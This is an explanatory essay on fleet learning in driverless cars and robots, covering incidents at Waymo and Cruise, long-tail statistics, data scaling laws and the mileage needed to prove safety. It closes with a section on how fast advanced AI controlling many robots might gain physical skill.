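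### San Francisco without traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service until the next day.

The software treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a person at the company to confirm that it could go.

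A car sends these remote staff its camera images and a question. They answer it or suggest a route, but the software still does the driving. This works well as long as only a few cars need help at a time. For example, if 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, eight or nine people can keep up. If an outage raises that to ten questions per car, the company needs more than 80 people. Waymo said that a backlog of this kind delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

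The weakness appeared only when hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once, so more ordinary miles would not have revealed it. A single taxi at a broken traffic light would get its answer quickly and drive on, and its recording would look like a success. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was small, and the step became riskier as the fleet grew. To find the problem in simulation, engineers would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with the people answering its requests.

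The case also shows a disadvantage of fleet learning, which is that cars sharing one policy hesitate in the same situations. When the traffic lights are out at an intersection, human drivers make different decisions, some too timid and some too bold, so a few will always get through.

Waymo announced its fix three days later. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could handle dark traffic lights more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency plans. The fix can't be properly tested until another large outage, but it came much faster than the school-bus repair, probably because the cars could already drive through such intersections and Waymo only had to let them do so more often.

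Blocked roads can be serious even when nobody crashes. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government, according to the article, so they don't affect Waymo's safety figures.

### A child hit near a school

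In January 2026 a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened another investigation.

Waymo said that the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and that its taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. By these figures, the taxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed.

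If the model is right, the car reacted better than almost any person could have. But the comparison begins when the child comes into view, and a careful driver who saw parked cars and children outside a school might already have been going more slowly. Waymo can simulate the same scene at different approach speeds. It is harder to decide how much slower its taxis should drive past every school, when a child will run out on only a tiny fraction of those trips.

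## Rare situations and the experience needed to meet them

Stopped school buses and children running out from behind parked cars are uncommon on any one trip, but every large fleet meets them. Much rarer situations, known as the long tail, are together still common enough to matter. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives a disco ball as his example, according to Tech Brew (2026). No engineer would think to ask a fleet for clips of disco balls, so the cars have to come across one. The number of miles that takes, and the number of surprises left afterward, depend on how unevenly the rare situations are distributed.

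### How surprises become rarer

Suppose a situation occurs at random, on average p times per mile. The chance that a fleet has not met it after N miles is about e^(−pN). For a situation that occurs once per million miles, that chance is 37% after one million miles and 5% after three million.

Adding up all situations gives the rate of surprises still to come:

surprises per mile = Σ p_i · e^(−p_i N)

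Each term is the rate of situation i multiplied by the chance that the fleet hasn't met it yet. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) analyzed this sum for a very simple learner that memorizes every case it has seen and fails on every new one.

The result depends on the rates. Let the k-th most common situation have the rate C · k^(−a), where C is a constant and a is greater than 1. After N miles, the fleet has probably met the situations with a rate well above 1/N and missed most of those well below it. The boundary is where C · k^(−a) = 1/N, which gives k = (CN)^(1/a). The situations beyond that point have a combined rate of about C · k^(1−a) / (a − 1). Inserting the boundary value of k gives

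surprises per mile ∝ N^(−(a−1)/a)

| a | Exponent | Ten times the miles divides surprises by | Miles needed to halve surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.17 | 1.5 | 64 times as many |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 2.2 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | −0.50 | 3.2 | 4 times as many |
| 3 | −0.67 | 4.6 | 2.8 times as many |

If all situations were equally common, progress would be much faster. After driving enough to meet each situation once on average, a fleet would have missed 37% of them. After ten times as many miles, it would have missed 0.005%. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work independently found the same two curves.

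Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two imaginary cars that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first car's surprises come from 100 causes, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see every cause about ten times and could fix them all. The second car's surprises come from 100,000 causes, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that with so many rare causes, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not be enough.

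Engineers can get some idea of which case their fleet is in. Hutter notes that ecologists use the same sum to estimate the chance of discovering a new species. The expected number of situations that a fleet has met exactly once is Σ p_i N · e^(−p_i N), which is N times the rate of surprises. Engineers can therefore estimate that rate by dividing the number of situations seen exactly once by the miles driven. Koopman's second car would meet about 990 situations exactly once in a billion miles, or almost one per million miles, so nearly all the danger would remain. For the first car, the number would almost certainly be zero. By this measure, Google's waste-sorting robots had many more surprises to meet, since most of the combinations of waste they found in offices appeared only once.

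### What the exponent might be in driving

Nobody appears to have measured *a* for driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the long-tail problem had no rigorous definition and that nobody had analyzed its properties. Measuring *a* would require a list of situations, and the result would depend on how finely the list divided them. A cyclist at night in the rain could count as one situation or as a combination of three.

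*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorts 113,767 short segments of driving by several schemes, and whether every class appears depends on the scheme. With a coarse scheme, every class had appeared after 12,233 segments. With the full scheme, 3,702 classes never appeared. An intermediate scheme produced 175 observed classes, 15 of which contained 75% of the segments. A power law with that concentration would have an *a* of about 1.3, but it would also put 30% of the segments in the most common class. The top three classes had about 10% each, so one power law doesn't describe the whole distribution.

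Studies have also measured exponents for how driving models improve with more data. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations from the carmaker Li Auto. The average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path fell with an exponent of −0.188, so ten times the data cut this error by about 35%.

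Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from the chipmaker Nvidia. Error fell with more data, following a power law with an exponent of about −0.4, but toward a floor of more than half its starting value. By their formula, improving the final result by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours. The floor was partly due to the model, since one with 1.7 times as many parameters needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's result with 8,192.

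The long-tail formula doesn't apply to these two exponents, because the path error comes mostly from ordinary driving, where a model can be slightly off without having met anything new. Path error is also a poor guide to how well a model actually drives. When Naumann and colleagues let their models steer in simulation on two quiet highways, the car went about a kilometer before leaving the road, and training on more than 256 hours of data didn't increase that distance. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that safety in simulation improved quickly at first and then more slowly, while the path error kept falling.

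Companies testing in California have to report each disengagement, when the software fails or the test driver has to take over. The best company's rate fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). This fall can't be converted into an exponent either, because the public records don't include the type of road and the companies kept changing their technology. The case of a = 2 is a convenient illustration, and the true tail could be considerably heavier.

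### Meeting an event is not learning it

A known event that occurs once per 100 million miles would turn up about every 3.4 days in a fleet that drives 29 million miles a day, as Tesla's customers did in April 2026. A fleet that drives one million miles a day would encounter it every 100 days. At Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026, about 560,000 miles a day, it would turn up around every six months.

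But one example is rarely enough, and a fleet driving 29 million miles a day would need more than nine years to collect 1,000. Each example is useful only if a person or a system notices it, and it took outsiders to notice Waymo's school-bus violations.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's researchers searched for rare scenes to build a public test. They wrote criteria for ten categories, such as cyclists losing control, animals on the road and emergency vehicles blocking the way. Software applied the criteria to 6,391,012 miles of recordings and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of those as not rare, which left 0.03% of the total. An AI model also searched for particular unusual objects, but somebody still had to name them.

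Labeling a rare scene also takes judgment, because the driver may have responded poorly and there may be several good responses. For Waymo's test, people first found the earliest moment when the problem was visible. Software then proposed up to 64 paths the car could take from that moment and narrowed them to about a dozen, from which raters chose three. Each path started with 10 points and lost two for a danger, a traffic violation or a slow reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

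The new examples then need enough weight in training. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of situation that their model handled badly and included more examples of them, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

| Type of situation | Examples | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
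| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding 1,926 examples of joining a main road cut the error on that maneuver by about a quarter. If the general trend applied to this maneuver, the same improvement would have taken about 7 million more ordinary demonstrations. Targeted collection is evidently far more efficient, provided engineers know what to target.

Zheng and colleagues reported results only for the two types they had boosted, so the experiment doesn't show whether performance on other types got worse. It can get worse because training on new examples changes the same network that handles everything else. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) introduces a test for this kind of forgetting in general-purpose vision-language models that engineers have retrained for driving. A language model extracted the elements of each scene from its written description, and software scored rarer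 elements higher. People then checked the top-ranked scenes and selected 1,000 for the test. A company that retrains its system to handle school buses better should run a similar test on other rare situations before it releases the update.

### Handling what no car has met

Hutter's learner fails on everything new, but a neural network can sometimes handle situations it hasn't seen before. A car that has learned to steer around objects in its lane can avoid a disco ball even if it has never encountered one. Optimists about self-driving rely on this ability because no fleet will ever encounter every possible situation.

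Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by removing two of their 23 types of situation from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on highway obstacles than on the comparison types. It had apparently combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

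This is evidence against the memorizing model, but both missing types were combinations of familiar parts, and the measure was again path error. A parade float or a collapsing crane might contain parts that are themselves new.

Theory only partly supports the optimists. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied artificial data built from shared parts, much as sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words. When some parts were much rarer than others, a network's classification errors eventually fell with the same exponent as those of Hutter's memorizer, after a long first phase. In a second task, predicting the next item in a sequence, the rarity of the parts did not affect the long-run exponent. Shared structure therefore doesn't always remove the effect of rarity, and nobody knows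 whether driving is more like the first task or the second.

Once someone has recorded or imagined a rare case, simulation can produce many variations of it. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022) describes one method, which adds vehicles and pedestrians at random. Simulation could replace the nine-year wait for 1,000 examples, but in the formula it mostly gives more weight to situations the fleet has already met. It reduces the remaining surprises only to the extent that the generated scenes resemble situations nobody has recorded.

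Near-misses also help, because they are more common than crashes. If one kind of crash occurs once per 100 million miles and there are 1,000 near-misses for each one, a fleet driving a million miles a day would record ten near-misses every day. These are useful only if they have the same causes as the crashes.

A car can also handle a strange situation by recognizing that it is strange and asking a person for help. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" because a person can decide what to do when the software can't. But the software must detect when it needs help, and the dangerous surprises are the ones it misinterprets with high confidence. Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco blackout showed that the people answering requests can also fail to keep up.

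### Tests on rare scenes

Waymo's public test contains 4,021 segments, 1,505 of them reserved for scoring. Some of these come from cities that do not appear in the training material. A model sees the camera images up to the critical moment and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. It receives the raters' points for the best path it stays close to:

score = points × 0.1^x

Here x is 0 if the predicted path stays within a set distance of the rated one. At normal road speeds, the limit is 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise after three seconds. Beyond that, x is the excess divided by the limit, so a path 1.2 meters to the side of a 10-point path scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and is never below 4.

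Poutine, the best of the models that Xu and colleagues describe, scored 7.986, and the others scored between 7.5 and 7.8. Because the minimum score is 4, a model could average 8 by driving quite well everywhere, or by driving perfectly in two-thirds of the scenes and completely wrong in the rest, which are very different results for safety. In a separate comparison, training on the rare scenes raised a baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22.

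The test also casts further doubt on path error as a measure, since copying one driver's path closely isn't the same as choosing a sensible one. One entry, WayNet, had among the lowest path errors but one of the poorer scores, while another had a high path error and a score near the top.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a second collection, KITScenes LongTail. It includes construction zones, bad weather and accidents, and some of its driving instructions are deliberately impossible to follow. According to the paper, models that reason in words before choosing a path do not yet act consistently on that reasoning, so a model may correctly describe a closed lane and still drive into it.

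Both collections define "rare" broadly. KITScenes treats the most common types that make up 80% of an earlier data set as normal and most others as long-tail, so driving at night and changing lanes both count as long-tail. Waymo's 0.03% is stricter, but it is still about one mile in 3,000, so a fleet driving a million miles a day would record about 300 miles of such scenes. Human drivers have fatal crashes tens of thousands of times less often, about once per 100 million miles. The tests measure how well models handle uncommon driving, but a good score is weak evidence of how they would handle events that rare.

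### Proving that the cars are safe

Engineers can count surprises even when they can't learn much from them. Koopman's second car would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, nearly all with different causes, so fixing them would barely help. But counting them would establish the car's overall failure rate to within about 6%. Proof of safety depends on that count, which becomes harder to obtain as failures become rarer.

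Suppose a company wants to show that its cars fail less than λ times per mile. If the true rate were λ, the chance of driving N miles without a failure would be e^(−λN). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so N = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Under the statistical rule of three, a company needs about three million miles of driving without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the event happens less than once in a million miles.

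*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure is three divided by the human rate, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. If the cars do have fatal crashes and the company wants to compare the two rates precisely, it needs many more miles.

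| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Actual rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A larger difference takes fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, cars with half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would need about 1.1 billion miles, although the formula is less accurate for so few deaths.

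In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had completed nearly that many driverless miles, 271.3 million, by the end of June 2026, but the 275-million-mile requirement applies only to a record without any deaths. One death would raise it to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. The benchmark also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so a city taxi service would need its own benchmark.

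Supervised miles don't provide this proof, however many there are. Tesla's customers have driven more than 36 times RAND's 275 million miles, but that record, like Tesla's crash figures, measures the software and an attentive driver together. If drivers prevented 99% of the deaths the software would otherwise cause, software nine times as deadly as a human driver when unsupervised would still have a 76% chance of completing 275 million supervised miles without a death. Koopman and Widen (2024) also argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a company has to consider much more once it removes the driver, because existing safety standards assume that a person is supervising.

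A company can get some evidence from supervised driving by working out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports simulations of the moments after test drivers took over and counts the cases in which the car would have hit something. The accuracy of that count depends on the accuracy of the simulations.

Changing the software causes a similar problem for driverless miles. RAND's calculation assumes one fixed system in one fixed environment, but a fleet that learns keeps replacing its system. At Waymo's recent pace, a single version would have to run for about 16 months to complete 275 million miles. A version that lasted one month would complete about 17 million. That is more than enough for the no-failure tests on crashes and injuries in the table's first row, but far too few for the test on deaths.

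Miles driven before an update keep some value as evidence, since most of the car's behavior may be unchanged. But the company needs a separate argument that the update did no harm, and its tests could miss a rare new fault. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange among safety engineers, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if a company's miles are too few even under that assumption, its claim is certainly too optimistic. The same contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by careful design and testing, since companies always know something about a car before they put it on the road.

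## What more machines speed up and what they do not

A larger fleet drives the miles needed for a safety test sooner, but that helps only if the software does not change before the test ends. More machines also collect experience for learning faster, but training, checking and release may take as long as before.

| Case | Machines | Calendar time | Experience | Rounds | Start and end | Human work |
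|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's grasping arms, 2016 | 6 to 14 | 2 months | 800,000 attempts | 4 updates | 10–30% of random attempts; 82.5% in the final test | Swapping objects |
| QT-Opt, 2018 | 7 | 4 months | 608,000 attempts | Every 10 minutes in the last phase | 15–30% with a script; 96% | Replacing objects every four hours |
| Waste sorting, 2021–2022 | 20 to 23 | 24 months | 572,500 episodes | About weekly | 67% of objects from simulation alone; 84% | Labeling every episode, reshuffling waste |
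| Amazon's Robin | Hundreds of workcells | Not reported | 395,000 selected picks | Not reported | 92.3% with rules; 93.7% | Not reported |
| 16 robots, 2026 | 16 | 4 hours | 60 robot-hours | Every 50 training steps | Score of 0.88; 0.95 | Labels, resets, corrections |
| 96 robots packing phones, 2026 | 96 | About 8 hours | 9,834 episodes | Every 500 training steps | 79.2%; 98.3% | A label and a reset per episode |
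| Tesla's camera network, 2021 | About 1 million cars | 4 months | 1 million clips | 7 | No comparable rate | About 20 people |
| Waymo's taxis | About 3,000 | Since 2020 | 271.3 million driverless miles | Not reported | 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers; 82% | Remote and repair staff, number not reported |

The performance figures can't be compared between rows or, in some cases, within a row. The grasping arms' starting rate was measured during data collection and their final rate in a separate test. The 16-robot score includes partial credit, and Waymo's percentages compare its cars with human drivers.

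The calendar times also leave out earlier data collection. Wang and colleagues had 652.5 hours of recordings before their four hours of practice began. *SOP* compared policies trained on an eighth, a half or all of about 160 hours of earlier recordings, and those trained on more recordings still did better after three hours of practice on real robots.

Collection sped up roughly in proportion to the number of machines. The arms of 2016 together averaged 50 robot-hours a day. On one day in 2026, the 96 robots spent about 450 robot-hours moving, nine times as much, with 7 to 16 times as many machines.

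### A formula for calendar time

If collection and training take turns, the total time is

calendar time = R × (E/n + F)

R is the number of rounds, E the machine-hours of experience each round needs, and n the number of machines. F is the fixed time for training, checking and release. Suppose a round needs 1,000 machine-hours and three fixed days, and the machines work around the clock:

| Machines | Collection | Whole round | Ten rounds |
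|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 days | 7.2 days | 72 days |
| 100 | 0.4 days | 3.4 days | 34 days |
| 1,000 | 0.04 days | 3.0 days | 30 days |

A fleet a hundred times as large finishes only about 2.4 times as fast. Collection takes as long as the fixed steps when n = E/F, which here is 14 machines. In larger fleets, the fixed steps take up most of the round. For a company with 100 machines, halving the fixed time would make each round 1.8 times as fast, while buying 900 more machines would make it 1.1 times as fast.

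In one extreme case, the training set for Tesla's 2021 camera network averaged one ten-second clip per car, so driving time hardly limited the size of the set.

A company can also use extra machines to collect more data in each round instead of finishing the round sooner. In the example, 1,000 machines could gather 10,000 hours in the time that 100 machines need for 1,000 hours. The larger batch should produce a better policy, but that policy's mistakes will still appear only once it is running.

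*SOP* measured how fleet size affected learning time on its grocery tasks:

| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Robot-hours used | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 minutes | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 minutes | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 minutes | 4.8 | 92.5% |

The paper calls this speedup approximately linear, but four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one. The times roughly fit a fixed 48 minutes plus 130 minutes divided by the number of robots, though this formula misses the two-robot time by 13 minutes. If that pattern continued, no fleet could be four times as fast as one robot. Three data points are far too few to establish such a limit, and the paper leaves larger fleets as an open question.

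The third column shows that E wasn't constant either. Four robots used 65% more robot time than one to reach the same level. A likely reason is that robots working side by side run the same policy and repeat its mistakes, while a single robot begins its third hour having learned from the first two.

### What sets the number of rounds

Fixing one mistake often exposes the next. *Learning from Fleet Experience* divides packing a phone into ten steps, including passing the charger from one gripper to the other in mid-air and pressing the lid shut. A policy that usually drops the charger produces few recordings of closing the lid, so its faults at that later step stay hidden until the handover works.

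A large fleet can partly get around this. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, 4% of attempts would reach the last one. That would be about 400 of the 9,834 episodes that the 96 robots recorded, but only about 17 for a fleet of four in the same time. The larger fleet would have enough examples to start improving the last step while the earlier ones were still unreliable. But those examples would come from the old policy, and a new policy may approach the lid differently.

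The number of rounds also depends on how good the policy has to be. Physical Intelligence chose to stop after two rounds with RECAP, while Tesla's engineers needed seven before they were satisfied with the camera network.

### Does continuous updating remove the rounds?

Between 2016 and 2026, the time between updates shrank. Levine and colleagues updated their network four times in two months. Herzog and colleagues considered it impractical to update a large fleet after every new piece of data, so they collected data for about a week with each version. In the 2026 experiments, collection and training ran at the same time.

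Feedback still takes time. In the 16-robot system, uploading an episode and downloading a new policy together typically took about 80 seconds, and robots changed policies only between episodes. With a four-minute task, it therefore took more than five minutes for one attempt to influence a later one and for the result to come back. Four hours of practice allow at most about 45 such cycles in a row, however many robots take part. Continuous updating makes the cycles very short and lets them overlap, but each improvement must still follow the one before it.

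Some evidence suggests that the shorter cycle helps. *SOP* ran HG-DAgger and RECAP with and without continuous updates, and both did better with them. The robots also typically finished about twice as many episodes per hour, although that count includes failures. Wang and colleagues gave RECAP two separate rounds of about 60 robot-hours each, twice as much fresh data as their own method used. RECAP still scored 0.85, compared with 0.95 for their method. But their method also learned from old failures, so the difference doesn't come only from the timing.

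Updating without waiting becomes more valuable as a fleet grows. If every robot has to finish before the next update, each round lasts as long as the slowest robot takes. If each robot had a 2% chance of a long pause in any round, 8% of rounds would have such a delay with four robots, and 86% would with 96. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that a robot typically started a new episode every 4.1 minutes, and calculates that a round would have lasted 9.3 minutes if all 96 robots had waited for each other. Even if every pause had been of typical length, waiting would have reduced the number of episodes by 22%.

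The 2026 experiments also saved time by skipping most of the checks that the waste-sorting team had done between updates. The 96 robots received new versions during the run, and the researchers tested the result afterward.

That final test took 120 trials on two robots. At 4.1 minutes per trial, each robot would need about four hours, half as long as the whole training run. Testing every version this way would therefore have taken far longer than training. Unlike driverless taxis, robots that pack phones with people standing by can run an untested version, because a bad one causes little more than some failed attempts.

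### How long car software takes

Tesla's major FSD releases did not become more frequent as its fleet's mileage grew. Version 12 reached customers widely in March 2024, version 13 began to arrive around the end of November 2024, and version 14 followed in October 2025. Version 15 was not out by September 2026. The intervals were about eight months, ten months and at least eleven. Over the same period, though, Tesla also redesigned and enlarged its networks and sent out smaller updates between major releases.

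Public release dates don't show how much time went to checking and how much to the rest of the work. The same is true of the two and a half weeks per round in Tesla's camera project and the eight weeks Waymo took to update its cars after the school-bus incident in Atlanta.

More cars can shorten some checks. If a company sends a new version to 1% of a fleet that drives a million miles a day, it gets 10,000 miles of evidence daily. By the rule of three, within three days it would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 10,000 miles. For the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per million miles, it would need 300 days, or 30 days with a fleet ten times as large.

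Other checks have to wait for the school term or the next big power cut, however many cars there are.

### Work that grows with the fleet

The 96 robots completed 24 episodes a minute. If a person took one minute to label an episode and reset the scene, the fleet would need 24 people working without a break, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would need 250. Commercial work, such as that done by Amazon's Robin, avoids much of this labor.

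Repairs also increase in proportion to the number of robots. The researchers counted 30 faults in that one day, and at that rate 1,000 robots would have more than 300 a day. Software can restart a robot's control program, but operators still have to repair hardware. Five of the day's faults blocked recovery for 5 to 26 minutes, and four robots that stopped at 17:17 did not return before the run ended.

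Computing and network capacity also have to grow with the fleet. The project used 48 graphics processors in the cloud, one for every two robots. A typical phone-packing episode took up 1.58 gigabytes, so 24 episodes a minute came to about 5 gigabits a second. The connection could carry 30, but a thousand robots would need more than 50. Compressing the recordings would help, as would uploading fewer of them, which is what Tesla's triggers do for its cars.

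Remote staff are an exception, because the number needed can grow more slowly than the fleet. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that people were assisting its cars remotely 2% to 4% of the time. If the figure is 3% and the cars need help independently, a fleet of 100 needs three helpers on average, but about eight to cover nearly every busy moment. A fleet of 10,000 needs 300 on average and about 350 at busy moments, less than half as many per car, because random swings in demand are proportionally smaller in a larger fleet. This advantage disappears when something makes all the cars need help at once, as the San Francisco blackout did for Waymo.

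### One fault in every machine

Cars that share a policy also make similar mistakes. If a fault causes an accident once in ten million miles, one car driving 50,000 miles a year would have that accident once in 200 years, and its owner would probably never learn of the fault. A fleet driving a million miles a day would have one about every ten days. These accidents make the fault easier to find, but each one may injure someone, and every other car could make the same mistake.

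Fast updates can also spread a new fault. In the 16-robot system, 99% of policy deliveries arrived within 55 seconds. A version with a new fault would spread as fast as an improved one unless the company first tried it on a few machines.

Shared equipment can also make a whole fleet fail at once. The 96 robots depended on cloud servers for their movements and reached those servers through a single connection, so a failure of either could have stopped them all.

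### How one accident stopped Cruise

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had driven about five million miles without anyone at the wheel when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver had struck the woman first, thrown her into the Cruise car's path and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and steered the car toward the curb to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

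California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The company's early public accounts had left out the dragging. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in every other city.

In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that estimate was right, the chance of one in the first five million miles was between 5% and 39%. So either Cruise was somewhat unlucky to have the accident that early, or its estimate was too optimistic.

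The software repair took about five weeks, but Cruise didn't recover. Vogt resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce in December. It returned to the roads in 2024 with people at the wheel but never reopened its driverless service to the public. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the robotaxi business, stopped funding it in December 2024 and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars.

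Because Cruise's cars shared the same fault, a crash in San Francisco was also a reason to worry about its cars in Houston or Phoenix. Cruise collapsed partly for other reasons: the regulator objected to how it had reported the crash, and General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Waymo has also had fleet-wide faults, in how its cars handled school buses and dark traffic lights. It recalled its software and kept operating. A shared fault can stop an entire fleet, but what happens next depends on how serious the harm is and whether the regulator still trusts the company.

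### Variety that one machine could not gather

The calendar formula may undervalue large fleets because it treats all machine-hours as equal. A hundred cars in a hundred towns encounter more varied roads, weather and drivers than one car repeating the same commute for a hundred times as long. Waiting is also impractical for very rare events, because a single car could drive for centuries without encountering one.

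Differences between the machines can also help, as they did with the unevenly worn grippers of 2016. *Learning from Fleet Experience* allows a rough comparison between fleets and a single robot, which was trained on each task with RLT, a method that learns small adjustments to an otherwise fixed policy. Starting from the same policies, which averaged 81%, RLT reached 85% and the largest fleets reached 97.3%. Some of the fleets' lead probably came from variety, but the method and the amount of experience also differed.

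*SOP*'s results for one and four robots come closer to a fair comparison, and they don't favor the fleet. The single robot had reached 80.5% after three hours of practice. Four robots had practiced for three hours in total after 45 minutes, but they needed another 27 minutes to reach 80%. Variety evidently didn't make up for the shorter training time and fewer consecutive improvements. However, all the robots were doing similar shop tasks, and larger differences between their surroundings might have changed the result.

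People can also introduce some variety without buying more machines. In the T-shirt task, each robot switched between pink, green and blue shirts every five to ten attempts. This works only for differences people think of, whereas a fleet spread over many real workplaces also encounters unexpected ones.

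## What the fleets suggest about physical learning by advanced AI

Each policy in these fleets learned only one skill or a few, and people decided what to practice. Future AI could be much more capable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could control robots through a computer. If it controlled thousands of them, would it gain physical skill much faster than Google's robot arms or Tesla's cars did?

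None of the fleets had a learner like that, so their record is only indirect evidence. It shows what took up the time, and we can ask whether a better learner would remove each cause.

### Limits of the learner and of the world

A limit comes from the learner if a better learning method would remove it without any change to the robots or their surroundings, and from the world if even a perfect learner would face it.

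| Limit | Example | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Data per skill | 608,000 grasps for QT-Opt to learn to lift objects | Learner |
| Labels | People judged all 9,834 phone-packing episodes | Learner |
| Choice of what to try | One picking script produced 95% of AutoRT's episodes | Learner |
| Resets | People unpacked every phone | Both |
| Duration of a task | Two to three minutes to pack a phone | Mostly the world |
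| Wear | Gripper fingers changed shape over months | Mostly the world |
| Manufacture | Someone has to build each robot | World |
| Rarity | Large power cuts are uncommon | Both |
| Permission | California suspended Cruise's permits | Both |

Several of these are hard to classify because they depend partly on the robot's skill and partly on the world. Task duration is one example. Generalist's newer model folded a box in about a third of the original time, so much of that time was due to clumsiness, but glue takes just as long to dry however skilled the robot is. Similarly, a robot that can pack a phone could probably learn to unpack it for the next attempt, but it could not restore a broken glass.

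A learner that needs fewer examples of a rare event can learn from it sooner, even if the event happens no more often. If Tesla needed one example of a very rare event instead of a thousand, its nine-year wait would shrink to a few days.

The people who grant permission usually want evidence. Even a perfect driver would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to pass RAND's statistical test. A more capable AI could reduce that mileage only by offering other evidence that regulators accept, such as a convincing analysis of why the software is safe.

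If a better learner needed much less practice, testing would take up most of the time. Suppose it needed only a hundredth of the phone-packing practice that the 96 robots had. That is about one episode per robot, so the fleet would finish practicing in minutes instead of a working day, but the final test would still take about four hours.

### The case for a large speed-up

Today's fleets already copy skills from one machine to another, so copying is no reason to expect advanced AI to learn faster than they did. The 16-robot system typically delivered a new policy in 38 seconds, whereas a person who learns to weld can't copy the skill to a thousand colleagues. Copying does make each skill more valuable, provided that the machines have similar bodies. A version of RT-1 trained only on data from another type of arm never succeeded.

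A stronger argument is that better learners need fewer trials, and the number needed has already been falling. In 2018, Google's arms needed hundreds of thousands of grasps to learn one skill. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots improved at folding laundry with 300 attempts per round. Some of the data collection had only moved to an earlier stage, because their model had first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. But a company can do that general training once and use it for many skills.

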